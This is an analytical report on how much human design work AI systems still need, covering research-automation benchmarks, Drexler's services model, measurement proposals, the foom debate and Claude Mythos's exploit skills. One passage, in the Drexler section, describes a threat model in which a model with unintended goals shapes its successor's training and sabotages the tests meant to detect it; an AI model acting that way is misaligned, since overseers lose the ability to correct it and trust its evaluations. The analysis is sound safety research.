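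The average also hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users). A new model requires both kinds of work, so a company could automate most of its research tasks and still depend on people for the rest.

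Longer tasks needed more human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Agents mostly did coding, testing, troubleshooting and monitoring, with only a little high-level planning. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's researchers also had much more computing power by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

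Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's figures measure human design input per task as defined here, and their headline figures combine general and task-specific design. Most AI R&D is general design, such as better training methods or faster code. Automating it leaves task-specific hours unchanged unless the resulting models need less preparation for each task. Automation reduces those hours more directly when agents build environments or write rubrics for one skill that people would otherwise have to produce.

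### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Researchers sometimes call good judgement about what to try next "research taste", and many expected it to be among the last things AI would learn. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and tests the last two. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code, so being good at programming gives the model no advantage. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100, a graphics processor for AI, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

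Skill is measured by a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computation the expert needed / computation the model needed for the same score

The expert figure comes from the best human attempt at each task. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two per task. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run. The 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best expert attempts, but with only eight tasks it is unclear by how much.

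The trend depends strongly on the measure. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The final scores of the same models, however, have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. One likely reason for the difference is that scores improve slowly toward the end of a run, so a small gain in score can correspond to a large saving in computation. That saving is valuable to a company short of computing power, but it is weaker evidence that the models' ideas have suddenly improved.

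Sherburn fixed the research problem in advance, and so did not test how well models choose one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with those of experienced researchers. The test has 92 pairs, selected because the researchers were confident about them after discussion. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The comparison also treats human preference as the right answer, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them.

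These results fit what is known about who makes the decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. It concludes from the companies' statements that agents do most of the work and an increasing share of the review, which affects oversight, but that people still set the overall direction and approve major steps such as releasing a model. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played".

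Pistillo and colleagues also cite the rise to 26% as a sign that companies increasingly hand over important decisions, including safety assessments. The figure does not establish this, because a person still supervises and approves at the "leads" level, and the percentage does not separate decisions about direction from the many tasks involved in carrying them out.

### Drexler's account of AI services

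K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI development could be completely automated without creating a system that directs itself. People develop AI through many separate tasks, such as proposing designs, preparing data, running training and testing the results. Drexler proposed that an AI system could do each task as a service, with a defined request, limited resources and an end point. Much of the earlier writing about advanced AI had instead imagined a single agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code, becoming more capable each time.

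Progress could still compound, because better design tools would produce better testing tools, which would help produce better design tools. The process as a whole would improve, but no component would need to improve itself or have aims beyond its current job. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. Together, these services could do anything a general agent could do, including learning new tasks, and one of them could develop new services on request.

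If this is right, human design input could fall almost to zero without any increase in the kind of autonomous action that people worry about. That would cast doubt on Premise 4, because the same decline could lead to either a collection of bounded services or a self-directed agent.

AutoML-Zero, DiscoRL and AlphaEvolve carry out the kind of bounded task Drexler had in mind. Each searches for a design within limits that people set, and stops when the budget runs out. Opus 5.5's work in TasteVal was more open-ended but still bounded, because the problem and the amount of computation were fixed. Drexler was therefore right that much of AI research can be divided into bounded tasks, including some that require judgement.

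Critics mostly doubt that development will stay in this form. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a person to carry out their advice. They may also learn better, because they can choose which data to gather and which experiments to run. Events have partly supported this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic automate research with general-purpose agents that plan their own steps and use many tools, rather than with a collection of narrow programs. But the agents mostly receive tasks that would take a person hours or days, so companies are using them to provide something like services.

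That combination weakens one of Drexler's safeguards. He expected that independently built systems could check one another, which would make it hard for them to collude. But a company may use copies of the same few models to write code, review it and test the next model. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if such a model had goals its developers did not intend, it could influence the training of its successor and sabotage the tests meant to reveal the problem. The same unintended goal could then be present in every task, even if each task were bounded. Drexler's argument shows that this arrangement is unnecessary, but companies may still use it.

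A further disagreement concerns the people who remain. Drexler held that human oversight need not slow the process, because people could guide its aims without taking part in every technical step. Pistillo and colleagues reply with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people keep steps that used to take a share *h* of a project's time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

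1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If people keep 20% of the original work, the project can be at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Cutting the human share to 10% raises that limit to ten times, and cutting it to 5% raises it to twenty. The more a company has automated, the more it gains by handing over the next human step, and a competitor that does so first gets ahead. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

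The strength of this pressure depends on which steps people keep. Setting a direction once a month takes little time, so a company would gain little speed by giving it up, which supports Drexler. Approving every experiment takes far more time, so companies have a strong reason to stop. AI could then gradually take over setting the direction, without anyone deciding to hand it over, because a series of choices about which experiment to run next can determine where a research programme goes.

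## How the quantity could be measured

Researchers could measure human design input per task by the hours people spend on a task, the length of what they write for it, the number of settings they adjust, or how much a system's score drops without their work. Only hours match the definition used here, but the other three are easier to obtain.

### Hours of task-specific work

A team can measure hours by starting with a trained model and general tools and recording how long people work before the system reaches the set score. Almost nobody publishes such records. One of the few available figures appears in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which mentions that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks (roughly 80 to 120 hours) tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested, and less on the others. But the scaffolds served METR's whole collection of tasks, so the work was mostly general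 design.

Hours also depend on who does the work and when they stop. An engineer who has built similar systems may need a day for something that takes a newcomer two weeks, and many teams keep improving a system after it reaches the required score. Using several teams per task and counting only the hours until the system reaches that score would reduce both problems.

### Length of code, prompts and rules

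Anyone who has the files can count lines of code or words of instructions. In debates about how suddenly AI might advance, people have compared the size of a system's source code with the size of its trained weights, treating the code as what people put in and the weights as what the system learned. Neither size is a good guide to human work. Training sets the weights automatically, and an engineer can change a network from 10 layers to 100 by editing one number, so a network with ten times as many weights may have taken no extra effort to design. Much of the code that runs comes from shared libraries, which are general design because thousands of other projects use them.

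A more informative measure is how much new code a team has to write to move a system from one task to another, for example from a video game to a robot arm. Even this doesn't show how much work the design took, since ten lines may have taken an afternoon or a year.

Longer instructions are not necessarily more useful either. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested "Skills", which are folders of written guidance, sometimes with scripts and templates, that a model can consult for a class of tasks. Compact Skills raised the success rate by 19.0 percentage points, standard-length ones by 21.5, and the most comprehensive ones by only 0.7. Different tasks came with different Skills, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the contrast.

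The length of the guidance can increase while human work falls, because a model can write pages of it in seconds. Li and colleagues counted about two million publicly available Skills, compared with 37,000 in a count from January 2026. We can't infer from that growth how many hours people spent writing them.

### Settings tuned for each task

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 16 settings in DQN, 25 in its successor Rainbow and 34 in Agent57, a later system. These totals don't measure human input per task, because DQN's designers used the same settings for all 49 Atari games and so had none to choose for each new game.

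Adkins and colleagues proposed counting only the settings that have to differ between tasks. They start with the settings that work best on average across tasks, then find the smallest number that someone would have to adjust separately for each task to reach 95% of the score from full tuning.

They also measure how much of a method's performance depends on such tuning:

sensitivity = average of the best scores on each task − best average score with one fixed combination

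Scores first need a common scale, so that a task with large rewards doesn't dominate the average. Suppose combination A scores 1.0 on one task and 0.4 on another, B scores 0.5 and 1.0, and C scores 0.8 on both. Someone who tunes for each task would use A on the first and B on the second, for an average of 1.0. The best fixed choice is C, with an average of 0.8, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.2.

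Adkins and colleagues applied these measures to PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, in more than 4.3 million training runs on five simulated robots. They tested several modifications, some from DreamerV3, and none improved the tuned score while also reducing sensitivity. Two of DreamerV3's techniques improved the score but increased the need for tuning by even more. This shows that a method can get a better score partly by relying more on human tuning, so the score and the tuning have to be measured together. The findings do not contradict DreamerV3's own results, because the modified system was PPO and the five tasks were similar.

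Even among settings that matter, a few usually matter most. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) examined a robot-control method called VQ-BeT, which has 12 tuned settings. In a typical environment, the three most important accounted for 74.5% of the total sensitivity, compared with 25% if all 12 had mattered equally.

The main weakness of this measure is that it covers only what designers made adjustable. A developer may spend a week rewriting a prompt without changing a single setting, and a program can tune dozens of settings overnight without any human work.

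### Score lost without the human-made parts

Researchers can also remove what people built for a task and see how far the score falls. Li and colleagues did this for Skills, running 87 tasks with and without them on 18 combinations of model and scaffold. The average success rate was 50.5% with the Skills and 33.9% without. To compare systems with different starting points, they also calculated the share of failures that the Skills eliminated:

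gain = (success with Skills − success without) / (1 − success without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one scaffold, success rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, a gain of about 33%.

A small difference between scores with and without the Skills is hard to interpret. It could mean that the model doesn't need the advice or that it can't use it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 4.1 points from the Skills, but it solved just 16.0% of tasks without them, so it clearly had plenty of room to improve. Although people spent time writing them, the Skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, for example by prescribing an unnecessarily complicated method.

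The result also depends on how the model receives the guidance. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reused 84 of these tasks and found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which Skills to load, and when the useful Skills were mixed with irrelevant ones.

Most importantly, points don't measure hours of human work. A ten-minute note about a file format might add 50 points while a month of documentation adds none. Removing parts at the time of use also misses the work the developer did during training. Li and colleagues found smaller gains from guidance in software engineering (11.6 points) than in natural science (28.8 points), and suggested that models benefit less from guidance in fields their training already covers well.

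### A panel of tasks, repeated with each generation

The best way to measure hours would be to have people repeat the same tasks with each new generation of models. AlgoPerf, a competition for methods of training neural networks, already works similarly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced it, and *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) lists its nine standard tasks, each with a fixed target score and time limit. In one, a network has to reach an error rate of about 22.6% on classifying ImageNet pictures within roughly 14 hours. The method that reaches the targets fastest wins, and time spent tuning for a particular task counts.

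AlgoPerf measures computer time. A version for human design input could work like this:

1. Choose a panel of perhaps 50 tasks from different kinds of work, and set a target score for each. Publish half of them and keep the rest secret.
2. Assign several teams at random to each task. Give them the same model, the same general tools and the same computing budget, with a limit of, say, 200 working hours.
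3. Have each team begin with a plain written instruction. If the system misses the target, the team can improve it in any way it likes.
4. Log hours separately for task-specific design, supervision, general design, and operation or review.
5. Stop the clock when the system reaches the target on examples that the team has not seen. If it never does, record "more than 200 hours".
6. Repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, using new teams.

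New teams are necessary because people who solved a task last year would remember how. A few of the new teams should use last year's model. If those teams also need fewer hours than last year's teams did, some of the decline came from better general tools or know-how rather than from the new model.

The computing budget has to be fixed because computation can replace human work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a model's ability as a curve that depends on how much computation it uses, so a single score may be only a lower bound. Systems with similar scores can also use very different amounts of computation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed a model's success rate by at most 8 points, but changed the amount of text processed per solved task up to 40-fold.

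A panel should include work that no program can grade. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho proposed regularly retesting AI agents on real tasks from one's own job, and counted a task as done only if he would use the result. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing an article from survey data, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents he used in early 2026 failed at all three. The panel would record each task as "more than half an hour", a useful lower bound even though nobody knows how much longer the task would have taken.

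Ho's experience also illustrates why the log needs separate categories for design and operation. His forty or so comments on Claude's draft article were operation, but writing a style guide for all later articles would have been design.

### Work done before the model's release

A panel records only what people do after they receive a model, so it misses the work the model's developer did beforehand. Suppose a team needed 40 hours last year to build a system for reconciling company accounts, and needs one hour with this year's model. Between the two, the model's developer spent 3,000 hours building training environments for account reconciliation. The team's design input fell from 40 hours to one, but if we include the developer's work, design input rose to 3,001 hours.

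A report should give both the team's hours and the combined hours. The team's hours indicate how easily someone can now apply AI to the task. The combined hours are better evidence of how autonomously the system learned, because a system that needed 3,000 hours of preparation relied on people's design work to acquire the skill.

Environments that serve several skills are harder to classify. If the 3,000 hours went into office software in general, counting them all toward account reconciliation would overstate the design input for that task, and counting none would understate it. The developer could train a smaller model with and without the environments to see which other tasks improve. Where that is too expensive, the report could give a range, from a total that excludes the shared hours to one that includes them all.

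Evaluators can look for signs of preparation that developers may not disclose. For each public task, they can write a variant that needs the same skill and is about as hard for people, but uses unfamiliar rules or software, such as an invented accounting program. If teams need one hour of design work for the original and 30 for the variant, the developer probably prepared the model for the original. AlgoPerf uses a similar check. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an entry that can't train a hidden variant of a task quickly enough loses its score on the original task.

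Variants don't detect every kind of preparation. A model trained on thousands of invented accounting programs would do well on another one, just as training on artificial games could help with the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. Procedures that only one workplace uses, collected after the model's release, would be harder to prepare for.

### How the choice of average changes the result

Suppose a panel has ten tasks, each taking 40 hours of task-specific work in the first year. A year later, nine take one hour each and the tenth still takes 40. The size of the decline depends on how one summarises these numbers.

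| Summary | First year | Second year | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 hours | 4.9 hours | 8-fold |
| Geometric mean | 40 hours | 1.4 hours | 28-fold |
| Median | 40 hours | 1 hour | 40-fold |
| Slowest task | 40 hours | 40 hours | None |

The mean is the total divided by ten, so the one slow task dominates it. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten numbers, and it gives equal weight to equal percentage changes. The median is the average of the two middle values, so it doesn't depend on how long the slow task took.

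An employer who wants to automate all ten tasks should look at the mean, because it reflects the total time people spend. The median is better for showing what happened to a typical task. The geometric mean is useful for tracking proportional change, but it is very sensitive to small numbers. If the nine easy tasks took six minutes each instead of an hour, the decline in the geometric mean would rise from 28-fold to about 220-fold, although people would save only about eight more hours in total. A panel therefore needs a minimum entry, such as 15 minutes for reading the task and writing an instruction.

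Leaving out tasks that nobody completes can also make an improvement in the model look like an increase in design input. Suppose every team fails at the tenth task in both years, with a limit of 200 hours. With that task left out, all three averages show a 40-fold decline. If a better model then lets a team finish it in the third year in 150 hours, while the other nine tasks still take one hour each, the mean rises from 1 hour to 15.9.

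The median avoids this problem as long as teams complete more than half of the tasks. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their methods for incomplete survival times would work here too. The simplest safeguard is to publish the hours for every task, including those that nobody completed.

### What comparisons of scaffolds already show

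Evaluators have not run such a panel, but several have tested the same model with both simple and elaborate scaffolds. If models' need for human design is declining, the advantage of elaborate scaffolds over simple ones should shrink over time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest system built by outside developers on software repair tasks. The gap was largest in late 2024, when elaborate scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and later results showed signs that it was narrowing. But the institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

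METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether popular coding tools give models a longer time horizon than METR's own simpler scaffolds do. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR compared Anthropic's Claude Code with a basic loop called ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with a scaffold called Triframe for GPT-5. It then repeatedly resampled the results to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither tool was clearly better than METR's scaffold.

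This is good evidence that a scaffold can take a lot of work to build without improving a model's results on METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds no longer matter, because METR's tasks run without human help, while people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively. METR also thought small changes to its versions of the two tools might have moderately improved their results.

Starace found much larger differences on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. He ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, a second that writes a full plan before acting, and a third that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, excluding attempts affected by a software fault, and GPT-5.5's by only 6. He had predicted that more capable models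 would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. Among the three Anthropic models, the most capable gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions.

These figures are probably not typical of normal use, because Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. ReAct had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap.

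Together, the comparisons do not show a steady decline in the value of scaffolds. They also mostly concern general design, because each scaffold served a collection of tasks. Evaluators could make their next comparisons much more informative with little extra work by recording how many hours people spent on each scaffold and which tasks they built it for.

### What AI companies could report

Only the companies can measure the work that goes into training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Eight are relevant to how much work people still do. For each, Chan and colleagues rated how feasible the data would be to collect and how sensitive it would be.

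| Metric | What it would reveal about human input | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Hours spent on each kind of activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of the time AI saves | High | Low |
| Experiments with human, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Who proposes, analyses and decides | Low to moderate | High |
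| Headcount and performance | How many researchers each team needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to running AI agents internally | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

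Researcher time comes closest to design input. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen as, for example, writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output. To measure design input per task, the software would have to record which skill the work was for, because an hour of coding could go into a training method for every task or an environment for one. The software would raise privacy concerns and miss time people spend thinking away from the computer.

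Capital share is easy to calculate from existing accounts but hard to interpret. A company that spends $2 billion on research staff and $8 billion on computing has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%, even if people do the same work as before. Headcount is also hard to interpret, because Chan and colleagues expect that it could stay high or even grow until automation is nearly complete, as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.

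Permission lists record what a model is allowed to do, which can change without any change in design input. A company could let a model start training runs without approval one day and withdraw that permission the next. The written rules may also differ from practice, for example if people approve every request without reading it.

Since much of this information is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources. But companies may define terms differently, and outsiders would struggle to check the figures.

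### How developers could manipulate the figures

The easiest way to make design input seem to fall is to relabel task-specific work as general. A company that builds 500 environments for account reconciliation could record them under "office skills" or "reasoning". Some of this relabeling might be honest, since environments for one skill can improve others. But a developer that wants to advertise a general learner has a reason to use the broadest label. If regulators treated falling design input as a warning sign, developers would instead have a reason to use narrow labels. Chan and colleagues note that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention.

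Work should therefore count as general only if the developer provides evidence that it improved performance on tasks it was not made for. Otherwise, the hours would count as task-specific. Auditors could also compare a sample of time records with the environments, prompts and contractor invoices they describe.

Developers could also move work out of the design category by having users correct the system every time it runs, which would count as operation. Logging operation and review separately would expose this. If developers instead paid an outside firm for finished environments and recorded only the price, requiring suppliers to report their hours would expose the omitted work.

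The result also depends on which tasks are chosen. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make a method appear to need little tuning by testing it in easy environments where any settings work. Adding easy tasks to a panel would similarly lower the average hours. An independent body should therefore choose the tasks and target scores before the new models are available, and keep the old tasks when it adds new ones.

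## Does less design mean faster and less expected gains in ability?

According to Premise 2, systems that need less human design gain abilities faster and gain abilities nobody planned. The argument about speed goes back to a dispute over AlphaGo Zero. The best recent test of the claim about unplanned abilities is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

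Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson began debating in 2008 whether a single AI system might improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world far behind. They called this "foom", and Yudkowsky expected it to take weeks or hours rather than years. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he argued that DeepMind's new program was evidence for his side. His reasoning went roughly like this:

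1. Hanson expected accumulated knowledge of each field to prevent any one system from gaining many abilities quickly.
2. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better.
3. Hanson also expected that adapting AI to a field would take components from many companies, so no laboratory should get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was simple, and one laboratory built it.
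4. Go programs went from well below professional level to far above it in about two years, without any AI improving itself.
5. AlphaGo Zero lacks whatever makes people so versatile. But if progress is this fast without that ingredient, it is unlikely to be slow with it.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything it needs by playing itself. He replied that people had the same closed system to learn from and still took centuries. He added that anyone who now relies on the assumption that the real world is much harder to learn should write it down and watch for evidence against it.

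A comment under his post gives a reason to take the objection more seriously. The commenter estimated that a serious player gets through about 44,000 games in a lifetime, whereas AlphaGo Zero played about five million. The program needed over a hundred times as many games as a person, and it was fast because computers can play Go very quickly. A system that had to learn from clinical trials or house building could not speed up its experience in that way. Another commenter observed that most of what anyone knows comes from other people, and expected the same to be true of a general AI. Everything relevant to Go is on the board, but nobody can work out facts about China by thinking hard.

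Hanson replied the same month. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool but denied step 5. He argued that computers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that these tools together had never produced anything close to human versatility. In his experience of software, people solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and most of the work is managing the complications. He therefore learned little from one more tool, however good. He thought the complexity of the most broadly capable systems would be better evidence. The human brain was arguably one such system, and artificial ones would provide more evidence when they arrived.

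Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether a few simple tools, given enough data, could do nearly every job in the economy. Hanson doubted it but admitted that neither view was easy to prove wrong. One reader of his reply suggested that long-run data would favour Yudkowsky if it showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. A single Go program is not enough to establish that trend.

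### Extrapolating to zero human labour

Hanson had explained his reasoning at more length in a 2016 blog post about the original AlphaGo. A small team working in secret can greatly improve one product, he wrote, but a nation's economy contains so many products that no single innovation changes it much. An AI with roughly human ability at almost all economically important mental work would be as broad as a nation's economy, so he expected it to come from many teams sharing many small improvements, with no team far ahead. A Go program was as narrow as ordinary software, so a small team's success with it was not unusual. He invited his opponents to collect data on software projects and show that some kinds of AI combined unusual breadth with unusually large single advances.

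A reader commented on that post that AlphaGo had impressed people because adapting existing methods to Go took so little effort. Believers in foom, the reader wrote, were extrapolating from the falling design input in such cases to a point where building a new specialised AI would take no human labour, and only computing time would determine how fast superhuman specialists appeared. The reader thought this might have a big impact but doubted that it would produce general intelligence, let alone foom, since a program that bundles together specialists for playing Go, driving cars and writing sports reports is still only three specialists.

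This objection exposes a gap in the argument from design input. Suppose building each specialist took a minute of work instead of a year. Somebody would still have to decide that a specialist was needed and define success. The number of abilities would grow very fast, which supports the first half of premise 2, but somebody would have asked for each one.

### What general models have shown since

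Developers of general models trained one network on a huge range of text, rather than cheaply producing thousands of specialists as the reader had described. In 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of Yudkowsky's argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both models used a simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power, beat many specialised programs without fine-tuning, and improved further when OpenAI made them bigger. Hanson had asked for this kind of evidence, a broad system whose complexity people could inspect, and the network's design was simple.

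*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an assessment from about 2023, scored the predictions in the debate's original texts. Yudkowsky was clearly right about hand-coded knowledge. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a project whose staff typed in millions of facts about the world as logical statements, but modern models don't use it. Hanson was right about computing power, since progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computation. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996.

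The assessment found the importance of human knowledge harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero learned without it, but DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II began by learning from human players, and developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credited more people with work on data (18) than with work on the model's architecture. The assessment gave Yudkowsky less credit than he claimed for predicting that simple designs would generalise widely, because it found no clear statement of that prediction from him during the debate. Some commenters gave him more credit.

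Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the knowledge a system needs from the work of supplying it. Hanson was right that a broad system would need a vast amount of accumulated human knowledge, but developers could supply it in bulk as existing text, with very little design work for any one task. The need for this knowledge therefore did not prevent fast, broad gains. The reason was nearly the opposite of the one Yudkowsky drew from Go, because GPT-3 succeeded by learning from human knowledge, while AlphaGo Zero had succeeded without using it.

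Hanson's test of complexity is also less conclusive now than in 2020. The networks are still fairly simple, but training them involves thousands of environments and large teams of experts, which Patel takes as a sign of weak general learning. The test favors Yudkowsky if only the network counts, but there is good reason to side with Hanson if everything people do to train it counts too.

Neither man's prediction about who would lead was entirely right. Kokotajlo estimated in 2021 that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. That is a larger lead for one company than Hanson's account would suggest, but competitors did catch up. The assessment also credits Hanson with expecting improvements to spread easily between projects, as they did once nearly everyone had adopted the same kind of network.

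### Training for a task and generalising to it

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo drew a distinction that helps explain when abilities are likely to surprise people. In what he called the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. He compared this to electricity, a very general technology even though somebody has to design each appliance. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no training on them by reusing what it learned from others. His example was GPT-2, which achieved the best results of its time on several language tasks without any training for them.

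Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data was plentiful, perhaps even automating most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He thought it would be hard to apply to jobs like running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the competitors, the staff and what governments may do over the next few decades. Nobody can simulate these conditions millions of times, and there are too few chief executives to learn from. An AI would have to learn the necessary skills on other tasks and transfer them, much as people run companies with brains that evolved for a very different life.

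Only the second approach can produce abilities that nobody aimed at. To train a system for a task, someone has to choose the task and supply examples or a reward, so a list of the training tasks is a list of the abilities to expect. The system may still find a surprising method, as DQN did when it learned to tunnel through the wall in Breakout, but its developers knew it was learning Breakout. When a system generalises, skills from several training tasks can combine into an ability that is not on that list, and developers find out about it only if someone tests for it.

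The second half of premise 2 is therefore false for much of the historical decline in design input. Task-specific design fell between AlphaGo and DreamerV3, but each trained network could still do only the task its designers had given it. Unplanned abilities become likely when the decline comes from a model transferring skills between tasks, not merely from people finding an easier way to train for each task.

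Ngo treated the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. AlphaZero trained against itself and then faced opponents with different styles, which could count as either the same task or a new, very similar one. Similarly, whether an ability counts as unplanned depends on how far it is from what the system practised.

### Did anyone aim at Mythos's hacking skill?

Hacking into software requires finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could use, and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as taking control of the machine. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at both that it would give the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had combined several flaws in Linux to turn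 an ordinary user's access into complete control. Anthropic reported that the model had received no human steering for nearly all of the vulnerabilities it found.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at reasoning and agentic coding. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, reporting that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. If so, Mythos fits Ngo's second approach well, because a dangerous ability arose from training for other things.

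The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) proposes a different explanation. It hypothesizes that Mythos was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks and defence, and that most of the improvement came from that training. If so, the case counts against premise 2, because the sudden gain would have come from more task-specific design instead of less.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's account but doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests, reports much higher scores than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many kinds of benchmark. Training on hacking alone would probably not have produced such a broad improvement. But the scores would look much the same if Anthropic had made a better model overall and also given it security exercises. Only Anthropic has the records of the training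 environments that would resolve the question.

Even if nobody trained Mythos to hack, it did not have to generalise very far. Fixing bugs requires working out how a program can go wrong, which is also most of what it takes to find a vulnerability. The essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that language models do best on material resembling their training data, such as widely used open-source software. Linux and OpenBSD are both open source, so the model may have been doing a new task on familiar code. That would require less generalisation than doing the same task on a power station's private control system.

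### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos and partly because many older tests had become too easy to separate the models.

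Mythos's gain in finding vulnerabilities was unclear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic had just offered partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that several AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

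The jump looks much larger than seven months on individual benchmarks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities that have since been fixed. Mythos exploited 157 in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15, with two hours for each vulnerability and some security protections turned off. On another benchmark, with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Mythos took full control in 21 cases, and no other model did so with the standard scaffold.

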